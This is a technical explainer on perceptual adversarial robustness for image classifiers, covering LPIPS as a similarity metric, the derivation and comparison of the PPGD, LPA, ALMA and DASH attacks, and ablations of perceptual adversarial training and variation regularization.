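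*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) compared 13 metrics on BAPPS, NIGHTS and PieAPP, another collection of judgements about distorted images. LPIPS ranked fifth on BAPPS, seventh on NIGHTS and ninth on PieAPP.

| Metric | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
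| LPIPS | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Highest possible score | 79.7% | 76.6% | 100% |

*Agreement with human choices in Zhao and colleagues, for four of the 13 metrics. The highest possible score is below 100% where people disagreed with one another.*

DreamSim beats LPIPS by about 2 points on BAPPS, 8 on PieAPP and 21 on NIGHTS. DreamSim's BAPPS score is 68.3% here but 73.1% in Croce and colleagues, so the ranking within each paper is more informative than a comparison of scores across papers.

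General-purpose AI models can now outperform both LPIPS and DreamSim. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) tested metrics on the outputs of programs that edit pictures, combine them, or generate new views and 3D models. In two-alternative tests, LPIPS agreed with people 69.5% of the time, DreamSim 72.9% and GPT-5.4 77.9%. But LPIPS did slightly better than DreamSim on combined pictures, and all three scored about 97% on new views.

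By 2026, LPIPS is no longer the best model of human similarity judgements, although it remains competitive on some low-level distortions. These rankings are weaker evidence of how well LPIPS would define a threat model, because they mostly rest on two-alternative choices or quality ratings of visible differences, and the test images are not adversarial. Even NIGHTS has only a small same-or-different component, in which people called 20.4% of the altered pairs identical. *LipSim* (2023), a later metric, used only the two-alternative part because the rest was not yet public. Replacing LPIPS with DreamSim might therefore improve judgements about pose and content without giving a better limit for faint noise.

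Zhao and colleagues offer a reason to expect such a difference. They fitted a model of human judgement to each dataset, using activations from a neural network whose stages resemble successive areas of the primate visual system. For distortions such as blur, about ten dimensions were enough to predict people's choices, and adding information from the highest visual area made the predictions worse. For NIGHTS, the model needed roughly ten times as many dimensions, and adding information from that area greatly improved the predictions. If people compare images differently depending on the task, a single distance may not fit all their judgements, and PAT would need a metric chosen for its accuracy near the point where changes become visible.

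## Attacks that search inside an LPIPS bound

To measure a classifier's accuracy over an LPIPS ball, someone has to search each ball for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote two attacks that do this, PPGD and LPA. Both try to solve the same constrained problem:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

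Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and φ gives the normalized activations that LPIPS compares. The loss is a margin loss, adapted from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017:

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)=\min\Big(\kappa,\ \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x)-z_y(x)\Big)$$

The logit z_i is the raw score the classifier gives to class i before it converts scores to probabilities. If a picture of a cat scores 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", the highest-scoring wrong class, the loss is −1.5. The loss is positive when a wrong class outscores the right one, which means the attack has succeeded. The constant κ caps the loss at 1, so the attack gains nothing by increasing the lead of "dog" over "cat" beyond one point. Unlike cross-entropy, the margin loss also keeps a usable gradient when the classifier is extremely confident in the right answer.

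### The PPGD step

PPGD alternates steps and projections as PGD does, but its steps are harder to choose. An L2 attack can follow the gradient, while the best step under an LPIPS limit also depends on how strongly the metric's network responds to a change in each colour value.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image and J the Jacobian of φ there. For a small step δ, the loss rises by about gᵀδ and the activations change by about Jδ. If η is the step size in LPIPS, the best step solves

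$$\max_\delta\ g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

The gain grows in proportion to δ, so the best step uses the whole allowance and ‖Jδ‖ equals η. The method of Lagrange multipliers then applies: at the best point, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint. The objective has gradient g. The squared constraint, δᵀJᵀJδ = η², has gradient 2JᵀJδ. For some number c, therefore,

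$$J^\top J\,\delta=c\,g,\qquad \delta=c\,(J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

Setting ‖Jδ‖ = η fixes c and gives the full step:

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}$$

If J were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary L2 step, ηg/‖g‖. Otherwise, multiplying by the inverse of JᵀJ shrinks the step in directions where LPIPS is sensitive and stretches it where LPIPS is not.

An example is an image with two colour values, where J = diag(2, 0.5), g = (1, 1) and η = 0.1. The loss rises equally fast with either value, but LPIPS is four times as sensitive to the first as to the second.

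1. JᵀJ is diag(4, 0.25), and its inverse is diag(0.25, 4).
2. Multiplying the inverse by g gives the direction (0.25, 4).
3. J turns this direction into (0.5, 2), which has length 2.06.
4. Multiplying the direction by 0.1/2.06 gives the step, about (0.012, 0.194).

The second value changes 16 times as much as the first because changing it raises LPIPS so little. The predicted increase in loss is 0.206. A step of the same LPIPS size along the plain gradient would be (0.049, 0.049), with a predicted increase of only 0.097.

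PPGD therefore favours changes to which the metric is least sensitive. The attack works as intended if people are also insensitive to those changes, but otherwise it exploits an error in the metric. The formula also fails when the sensitivity is very low. If the 0.5 in J were 0.01, the step would change the second colour value by about 10, although colour values only run from 0 to 1. If it were zero, JᵀJ would have no inverse.

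### Finding the step without forming J

JᵀJ has one row and one column for every colour value in the image, which comes to about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and almost 23 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph. PPGD avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves JᵀJδ = g by repeatedly multiplying JᵀJ by a vector.

Each of these multiplications has two parts. For a vector v, the attack first changes the image by a tiny multiple of v and measures how the activations respond:

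$$Jv\approx\frac{\phi(\tilde x+hv)-\phi(\tilde x)}{h},\qquad h=0.001$$

This is a finite difference. The attack then holds the resulting vector Jv fixed and uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, to find

$$J^\top Jv=\nabla_u\big[\phi(\tilde x+u)^\top(Jv)\big]_{u=0}$$

In the two-value example, starting from zero, the first iteration of conjugate gradient gives (0.47, 0.47), which still points along the plain gradient. The second gives the exact direction, (0.25, 4). A real image can need as many iterations as it has colour values, but PPGD stops after five, so its direction is approximate. The attack then uses one more finite difference to estimate m, the length of Jδ, and multiplies δ by η/m to get a step of the right LPIPS size.

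The published pseudocode appears to contain a mistake at this point. It replaces the current image with (η/m)δ, which would discard the picture and keep only the step. The main text describes adding the step to the current image, as here:

```
PPGD
  x̃ ← x + small random noise
  repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of the margin loss at x̃
    δ ← result of 5 conjugate-gradient iterations on JᵀJδ = g
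    m ← ‖φ(x̃ + hδ) − φ(x̃)‖ / h
    x̃ ← x̃ + (η/m)δ
    if d(x̃, x) > ε:  x̃ ← project(x̃)
  return x̃
```

### Two ways back into the ball

When a step ends outside the ball, PPGD has to find a permitted image nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods.

Bisection searches the straight line between the original image and the altered one. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the edge of the ball, and repeats. Ten rounds locate the edge to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The result is the original image plus a fraction α of the whole change. Because the ball need not be convex, the line may cross its edge more than once, and bisection finds only one of the crossings.

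Newton's method starts from the altered image and moves in the direction that lowers its LPIPS distance fastest. With r = d(x̃, x) − ε for the excess distance, each update is

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x-\frac{r+s}{\|\nabla r\|_2^2}\,\nabla r$$

The constant s, set to 0.01, moves the target of each update slightly inside the ball. Without it, an update based on a linear approximation may stop just outside the ball. The method usually needs two or three updates.

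With J = diag(2, 0.5) as before, an attack that changes the two colour values by (0.1, 0.4) has an LPIPS distance of 0.283, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. Bisection multiplies the whole change by 0.707, giving (0.071, 0.283). Newton's method, without the extra constant, reaches about (0.032, 0.379) after three updates. Most of its reduction is in the first value, because LPIPS is more sensitive to that value. If the loss still rises equally with both values, its increase is proportional to their sum, which is 0.5 for the original change, 0.35 after bisection and 0.41 after Newton's method.

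### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

LPA does not project after every step. It lets the image leave the ball during the search and charges a penalty for the excess distance:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

Inside the ball, the penalty is zero and the attack follows the gradient of the loss. Outside, the penalty is λ times the amount by which the LPIPS distance exceeds the bound. Suppose that moving further out would raise the loss by 3 for each unit of LPIPS. With λ = 1, the move still raises the penalized objective by 2 per unit, so the attack keeps moving outward. With λ = 10, the move lowers the objective by 7 per unit, so the attack moves back toward the ball.

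The right λ differs from image to image, so LPA searches for it. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the image is then outside the ball, LPA multiplies λ by 10 and starts another round from the current image. λ can reach 100 by the fifth and final round. The early rounds put almost all the weight on fooling the classifier, and the later ones pull the image back towards the original while trying to keep it misclassified.

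LPA also measures its steps in LPIPS. It scales the gradient to an L2 length of 1, moves the image a short way in that direction, and divides the resulting LPIPS distance by the length of the move to get a rate m. For a target step η, it moves the image η/m along the gradient. The target starts near ε and shrinks to ε/10 by the end of the round, so with ε = 0.5 and 40 steps it falls from about 0.47 to 0.05.

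```
LPA
  λ ← 0.01;  x̃ ← x + small random noise
  repeat 5 times:
    for t = 1 to T:
      Δ ← gradient of [loss − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)], scaled to length 1
      η ← ε · 0.1^(t/T)
      m ← d(x̃, x̃ + hΔ) / h
      x̃ ← x̃ + (η/m)Δ
    if d(x̃, x) > ε:  λ ← 10λ
  if d(x̃, x) > ε:  x̃ ← project(x̃)
  return x̃
```

The final projection ensures that a successful result counts as an adversarial example within the limit. Fast-LPA, the version for training, skips it.

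Only the length of LPA's step depends on LPIPS. The step follows the gradient of the penalized loss, without correcting it by the inverse of JᵀJ. In the earlier two-value example, an LPA step inside the ball would be (0.049, 0.049). Its predicted gain would be less than half that of PPGD's step, so PPGD should be the better attack when judged one step at a time.

### How strong the two attacks are

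In practice LPA is usually much stronger. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks on a PAT-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, with AlexNet measuring the distance:

| Attack | Accuracy left, bisection | Accuracy left, Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | 4.2% | 2.4% |

*Externally bounded attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.*

Two differences between the attacks probably explain much of the gap. LPA can pass through images outside the ball before reaching one inside it, while PPGD has to return to the ball after every step. LPA also took more steps in the tests, with 40 in each of its five rounds, or 200 in total, compared with 40 for PPGD.

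The choice of projection matters far more for PPGD, which projects repeatedly, than for LPA, which projects at most once. Changing only the projection routine moves PPGD's result by 16.5 percentage points. The paper's versions differ on which routine produced the published results. An early preprint says bisection was used throughout. A later version names Newton's method but introduces it as "the second projection method we explored". In the instructions for the released code, *perceptual-advex*, the CIFAR-10 test commands specify Newton's method, while the ImageNet-100 commands use the default. The main ImageNet-100 results for self-bounded PAT, 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA, are consistent with Newton's method but not with bisection.

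An attack that finds a misclassified image inside the ball proves that the classifier can fail there, but a failed attack is very weak evidence that no such image exists. Each accuracy in the table is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy over the ball. For example, running only PPGD with bisection would have given 45.2% for a classifier whose true accuracy is at most 2.4%.

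A single attack can also distort comparisons between classifiers:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PPGD | CIFAR-10, LPA | ImageNet-100, PPGD | ImageNet-100, LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 6.3% | 0.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Manifold regularization | 8.7% | 9.1% | not tested | not tested |
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 26.6% | 9.8% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

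*Accuracy under each attack in Laidlaw and colleagues, with an AlexNet limit of 0.5.*

Under PPGD, the L2-trained network for ImageNet-100 seems to be about three quarters as robust as self-bounded PAT. Under LPA, both networks have close to zero robustness. But PPGD was slightly stronger than LPA against manifold regularization, a defence that trains without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT is more robust than manifold regularization under PPGD but less robust under LPA. It is safest to run both attacks on every image and count the classifier as correct only if it withstands both, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

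On CIFAR-10, PAT's AlexNet-bounded classifier was trained with a limit of 1, twice the limit in this test, but LPA still cut its accuracy from 71.6% on unaltered images to 9.8%. PAT gives higher accuracy inside the LPIPS ball than Lp training does, but the classifier is still far from reliable there. The case for PAT therefore has to rest on its performance against other, less thorough attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that accuracy under LPA can still serve as a guide to robustness against other attacks, because the classifiers that did best under LPA also had the best union and unseen mean accuracies. They also found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were vulnerable to LPA too. But accuracy under LPA is a rough guide. On CIFAR-10, manifold regularization nearly matches AlexNet-bounded PAT under LPA (9.1% against 9.8%), but its union accuracy is 21.2%,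 against 27.8% for PAT.

The choice of network for measuring distance can affect the results as much as the choice of attack. The early preprint compared self-bounded and externally bounded attacks on a PAT classifier for ImageNet-100. An attack succeeded only if the classifier predicted a specific wrong class, chosen at random, which is harder to achieve than just any error.

| Attack | AlexNet, limit 1 | Classifier's own activations, limit 0.5 |
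|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 50.5–55.7% | 60.8–62.1% |
| LPA | 0.4–2.0% | 58.4–59.0% |

*Accuracy left in the early preprint of Laidlaw and colleagues. Each range covers the two projection methods.*

The AlexNet limit is twice the self-bounded limit to allow for AlexNet's larger distances. LPA's large advantage almost disappears in the self-bounded test. This may be partly because the classifier computes its label from the last group of activations that LPIPS compares, so limiting changes to those activations also limits changes to the logits. When AlexNet measures the distance, an attack can change the classifier's activations a great deal as long as AlexNet's own activations change little. A high score in a self-bounded test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses a different measure of similarity.

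### Finding closer adversarial examples

At an AlexNet limit of 0.5, LPA leaves accuracy so low that a better attack could hardly reduce it further. A better attack might make more difference at smaller limits, where changes are harder to see. One way to check is to search for the closest adversarial example to each image and compare its distance with that of the example LPA finds.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, did this with an attack called ALMA. It reverses the roles of distance and loss:

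$$\min_{\tilde x}\ d(\tilde x,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde x)\neq y$$

An exact solution would show whether an image is vulnerable at any given limit ε, because the image is vulnerable whenever its closest adversarial example lies within ε.

Rony and colleagues object to ordinary penalty attacks because the best penalty weight can vary by orders of magnitude between images and between classifiers. LPA tries values a factor of ten apart and holds each one fixed for a whole round. ALMA adjusts its weight at every step, according to whether the classifier still gives the right answer. It measures this with the ratio

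$$v=\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is negative once the classifier makes a mistake. Rescaling the logits leaves v unchanged, as with one of AutoAttack's losses, but it changes the plain margin that LPA uses.

ALMA then minimizes the distance plus a penalty P(v):

$$P(v)=\begin{cases}\mu v+\mu\rho v^2+\tfrac16\rho^2v^3 & v\ge 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu v}{1-\rho v} & v<0\end{cases}$$

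The multiplier μ is the adjustable weight, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends. At each step, ALMA moves μ towards the slope of P at the current v. With μ = ρ = 1 and v = 0.5, the classifier is still right and the slope is 2.125, so μ rises. With v = −0.5, the classifier is wrong and the slope is 0.44, so μ falls and the attack prioritizes reducing the distance. Setting μ directly to the new slope makes it spike, so ALMA averages the new slope with earlier values. On one handwritten digit, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

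The step size stays constant until ALMA finds its first adversarial example. It then shrinks gradually to a hundredth of its starting value while the attack refines that example.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with LPA on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. LPA needs a limit in advance, so they ran it inside a binary search for the smallest limit at which it succeeded. They also built a simpler penalty attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, which used nine rounds of 1,000 steps to find a good penalty weight.

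| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LPA with binary search | 0.0539 | 0.0579 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.0247 | 0.0159 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.0060 | 0.0113 |
| Simple penalty attack | 0.0047 | 0.0207 |

*Median AlexNet LPIPS distance of the adversarial examples in Rony and colleagues, as a geometric mean over three classifiers for each dataset. Smaller is better for the attacker.*

All four attacks eventually fooled the classifiers on nearly every image, so they can be compared by distance alone. LPA's examples were about nine times as far from the originals as those of the longer ALMA attack on CIFAR-10, and five times as far on ImageNet. The binary search was accurate to 0.001, so its error is too small to explain the gap. The simple penalty attack also found closer examples than LPA on both datasets, although it uses the same general approach. LPA's weakness is therefore probably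 in how it searches for the weight and sets its steps, not in its use of a penalty.

None of the six classifiers was trained with PAT. For each dataset, one had ordinary training and two had adversarial training with Lp limits. The results don't give a corrected accuracy for PAT, but they show that LPA can miss much closer adversarial examples. If a PAT classifier scored well under LPA at a limit of 0.1, for instance, that score would need checking with ALMA or a similar attack before anyone relied on it. Rony maintains *Adversarial Library*, a collection of attack code that includes an LPIPS distance and could be used for such a check.

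### LPIPS as a penalty and as a yardstick

*Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) penalizes changes in network activations instead of setting a limit on them. To explain a classifier's decision, it searches for the smallest image change that alters the label. Without the penalty, this search can follow very steep gradients to images unlike any real photograph. The penalty discourages this, and the resulting changes tend to fall on the objects in the picture, so they indicate which regions the classifier relies on.

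More often, researchers build an attack around some other measure and report LPIPS afterwards. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's. At each stage, every attack alters the current image, and DASH blends the results into a weighted average that becomes the input to the next stage. Training chooses the weights by minimizing

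$$1.3\,f_y(\tilde x)+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde x)\big)$$

where f_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The loss thus penalizes a drop in SSIM, the older structural measure, and not a rise in LPIPS. Nafi and colleagues say that other similarity measures gave comparable results in its place.

Chaining two stages instead of using one raised the attack's average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5% against one adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. These averages cover tests with and without extra defences that clean up the input. But the average LPIPS distance also rose, from 0.003 to 0.012.

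Nafi and colleagues also compared DASH with recent attacks designed to be hard to see. Against a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, without the extra defences, the results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.8% | 0.016 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 0.021 |
| DiffAttack | 82.8% | 0.040 |
| AutoAttack | 78.4% | 0.027 |
| AdvAD | 66.8% | 0.027 |

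*Results from Nafi and colleagues. DiffAttack and AdvAD both use diffusion models.*

With careful tuning, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack succeeded as often as DASH and beat both newer perceptual attacks on success rate and LPIPS. DASH had a larger advantage over it when the extra defences were in place. Averaged over tests with and without those defences, DASH succeeded on 99.6% of images and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 78.7%.

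These success rates are not comparable with the PPGD and LPA results because DASH has no hard LPIPS limit. Nafi and colleagues note that an attack can't simply clip an image to a chosen SSIM or LPIPS value. An average of 0.016 could include some images with much larger distances. Calculating accuracy over an LPIPS ball would require counting only the successes within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. The main comparisons also include no PAT classifier, so they don't show how well PAT would resist DASH.

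Researchers still use LPIPS to measure distortion in late 2026. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines attacks that limit the sum of all changes to an image, which often concentrate large changes in a few places. When the change to any single value was also capped, the changes spread out and the median LPIPS distance on ImageNet fell by 68% for one attack and 38% for another. Like *RAID*, the paper claims only lower measured distortion. That caution is sensible because *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) had already concluded from experiments that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing attacks, since an attack can fool the metric too.

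## The perceptual adversarial training loop and its variants

PAT keeps the min-max structure of earlier adversarial training and changes the set that the attacker may search. Laidlaw and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_{ce}(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\Big]$$

Here d is the LPIPS distance and L_ce is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives the correct label. If f gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original photograph, the loss is 0.11. If an attack lowers that probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61, and PAT trains on this larger loss.

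PAT approximates the inner maximum with Fast-LPA, which takes ten gradient steps per image. LPA takes up to 200, which makes it too slow to repeat throughout training.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, each training step uses a batch of 50 images:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered images and select those it labels correctly.
2. Attack each selected image with ten iterations of Fast-LPA.
3. Replace the selected images with their altered versions and leave the rest of the batch as it was.
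4. Compute the cross-entropy on this mixed batch and adjust the weights to lower it.

The dataset has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 1,000 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues make 100 passes, for 100,000 updates in all.

The selection in step 1 comes from 2019 work by Yogesh Balaji and colleagues. An attacker doesn't need to alter an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and skipping such images lets the classifier learn their ordinary versions first. A new network with ten classes is right about one time in ten, so PAT attacks about five images per batch at the start. Once the classifier is right 80% of the time, PAT attacks about 40. Training therefore starts out close to ordinary training and becomes more adversarial as the classifier improves.

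Fast-LPA makes a single round of steps, while LPA makes up to five. It raises the penalty weight λ and shrinks the step size η within that round:

```
Fast-LPA
  x̃ ← x + small random noise
  for t = 1 to T:
    λ ← 10^(t/T);  η ← ε · 0.1^(t/T)
    Δ ← gradient of [loss − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)], scaled to length 1
    m ← d(x̃, x̃ + hΔ) / h
    x̃ ← x̃ + (η/m)Δ
  return x̃
```

The loss inside the attack is the margin loss from LPA, although the weight update uses cross-entropy. Both increase as a wrong class gains on the right one. With T = 10 and ε = 0.5, the schedule is:

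| Iteration | λ | Step size in LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 6.31 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 |

The first two steps add up to about 0.71, so an attack that moves straight outward can leave the ball on its second step. Whether it comes back depends on λ. If moving outward raises the loss by 3 for each unit of LPIPS, the penalty outweighs the gain from the fifth iteration on, and the attack moves back toward the ball. If the loss rises by more than 10 per unit, the penalty never outweighs the gain. An image near the ball's edge can't settle exactly on it, because every step has its full scheduled length.

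Fast-LPA also has no final projection, so some of its images end up outside the ball. These images can't be used to measure a classifier's accuracy inside the ball, so Laidlaw and colleagues use Fast-LPA only for training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark that covers many kinds of attack, also trains its LPIPS-robust networks with Fast-LPA.

### When the classifier measures its own distance

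In self-bounded PAT, the constraint depends on the weights that training is changing:

$$\|\phi_\theta(\tilde x)-\phi_\theta(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Self-bounded PAT departs further from the theory behind adversarial training because its set of permitted images depends on the weights being trained. Danskin's theorem, which justifies updating the weights at the worst-case image, assumes that this set does not depend on the weights.

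One risk is that training shrinks the ball. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the normalized activations change by 0.5 for each unit of some warp, so the attacker can warp the image by one unit. If training doubles this rate to 1, the attacker can warp it by only half a unit. The worst-case loss can then fall even if the classifier handles a full unit of warping no better than before.

Two features of the method limit this risk. LPIPS normalizes the activations, so the network can't shrink the ball by multiplying them all by a constant. The update also treats the altered images as fixed inputs, so its gradient doesn't directly favor a smaller ball. The ball could still shrink as a side effect of other changes. One could check for this directly by measuring how much warping or recolouring fits inside the ball at several points in training.

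The distance may also come to match human judgement less closely. An early preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues correlated several versions of LPIPS with how often people noticed changes. The correlation was 0.84 with activations from an ordinary ResNet-50 but 0.62 with those from a PAT-trained one, barely above the 0.58 for plain L2 distance. It was also low for other robust networks, at 0.70 after L∞ training and 0.61 after AlexNet-bounded PAT. Adversarial training in general therefore seems to weaken the match, whichever network sets the bound, but only self-bounded PAT continues to measure distance with the changed network.

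In practice, the self-bounded ball does not collapse. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier has a union accuracy of 21.9% against L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, whose limits do not depend on the classifier's activations. The network trained on L∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 1%.

### What the ablations show about ε

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Laidlaw and colleagues ran several on self-bounded PAT for CIFAR-10:

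| Change to training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = 0.5) | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| Attack every image | 74.5% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 6.5% | 26.8% |
| Add a projection | 83.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 73.3% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Reduce ε to 0.4 | 84.1% | 31.1% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 67.4% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
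| No shrinking of steps | 82.7% | 37.5% | 43.3% | 39.7% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 17.2% |
| No increase in λ | 85.1% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 27.8% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Neither schedule | 82.1% | 36.7% | 41.9% | 44.8% | 73.4% | 0.9% | 19.6% |

*Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in Laidlaw and colleagues. Union accuracy covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.*

Attacking every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, raises union accuracy by 4.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The gain comes from StAdv, the warping attack, under which accuracy rises by about ten points, while accuracy under the other three attacks in the union falls slightly. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is 29.8%, for L∞. Union accuracy is already close to that limit at 26.8%, so further protection against warping would add little.

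The projection experiment matters most for interpreting PAT results. Projection pulls every training image back inside the ball, as the objective requires. Laidlaw and colleagues had omitted this step to save time, and adding it cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. Their explanation is that unprojected attacks overshoot, so the classifier trains on larger changes than the nominal ε suggests.

To test this, they trained without projection at ε = 0.4 and got results they describe as closely matching projected training at 0.5. Clean accuracy (84.1% and 83.9%) and union accuracy (4.9% and 5.8%) are close, but the projected version does better under each of the four attacks in the union, by nearly eight points under StAdv. The experiment supports the overshoot explanation but gives only a rough conversion between the two values of ε. If the same ratio held at other sizes, unprojected training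 at 0.5 would resemble projected training at about 0.63.

In PAT training, ε is the distance at which a penalty begins, and the attack often exceeds it. In a PPGD or LPA test, the final projection enforces ε as a limit. Training and testing at ε = 0.5 therefore cover different images, and someone who reimplements PAT with a projection should expect much weaker results at the published ε.

Robustness also depends strongly on ε. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts union accuracy by more than three quarters, mainly because accuracy under StAdv falls from 46.4% to 10.3%. Clean accuracy changes by less than two points. A small difference in effective ball size can therefore be mistaken for a large difference between training methods.

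The same ε can also give different ball sizes. The commands in *perceptual-advex* set ε = 0.25 for both ImageNet-100 versions of PAT, one using the classifier's own distance and the other using AlexNet's. Since AlexNet's distances are about twice as large on ImageNet-100, the AlexNet-bounded classifier trains on changes roughly half as big.

Overshoot may also help explain the results for the two schedules. Without the increase in λ, clean accuracy rises, accuracy under StAdv drops and union accuracy falls to 8.1%, much as with a smaller ball. If the steps don't shrink either, union accuracy recovers to 19.6%. Long final steps can carry an image well outside the ball, which would restore its larger effective size.

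Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that PAT works best with both schedules. Using both does give the highest union accuracy, but it is only 2.3 points higher than with neither, and using neither gives higher unseen mean accuracy (49.2% against 45.6%). Each row gives a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, so such small gaps are weak evidence.

### Penalizing variation inside the ball

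PAT's objective depends on one image in each ball, the one with the highest loss. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, add a penalty for how much the network's output varies across the whole ball. They call this variation regularization. Applied to PAT, it gives the objective

$$\min_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathcal L_{ce}(f(x'),y_i)+\beta\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

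S(x_i) is the LPIPS ball around training image x_i, h gives the classifier's logits, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues call this weight λ, which Fast-LPA also uses for its own penalty weight.

If the worst-case cross-entropy is 1.2 and the two most different outputs in the ball are 5 apart, then β = 0.1 gives a total loss of 1.7. Narrowing the gap to 2 with the cross-entropy unchanged lowers the total to 1.4.

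The penalty ignores the correct label, so an altered picture of a cat counts equally towards the gap whether it raises or lowers the "cat" score. Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method, differs by penalizing the distance between the outputs for an original image and its adversarial example. If one permitted image raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, each logit is only 3 from the original's, but variation regularization penalizes the full gap of 6.

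#### Why less variation might help against other attacks

The reasoning compares two threat models: S, which the trainer uses, and a larger one, T, which the attacker uses and which contains S. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over each. Dai and colleagues define the variation over T as the average, across images, of the largest gap between outputs:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{a,b\,\in\,T(x)}\ \|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big]$$

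They then prove that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ limits how fast that output can change with h. When h gives the logits, σ is 1. The proof uses the fact that the worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T. Their outputs therefore differ by at most the largest gap in T, and their losses by at most ρ times that gap.

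The trainer doesn't know T, so the bound is useful only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. Dai and colleagues call a function that guarantees this an expansion function. They prove that one exists when h is linear, both threat models are built from Lp balls, and the ratio B of the most to the least that h can stretch a change is finite. For two L2 balls, the variation over the larger one is at most the variation over the smaller one multiplied by B and by the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller. If B = 3 and the radius doubles, the variation can grow at most sixfold.

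No such proof exists for neural networks. Dai and colleagues instead measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks. For L∞ and L2 balls, a straight line with a fairly gentle slope lay above all the points. They then used such lines to predict losses under larger attacks. For a network trained on L∞ attacks, regularization cut the variation from 4.90 to 0.98. The predicted loss under StAdv fell from 9.87 to 3.05, and the measured loss fell from 5.13 to 2.11.

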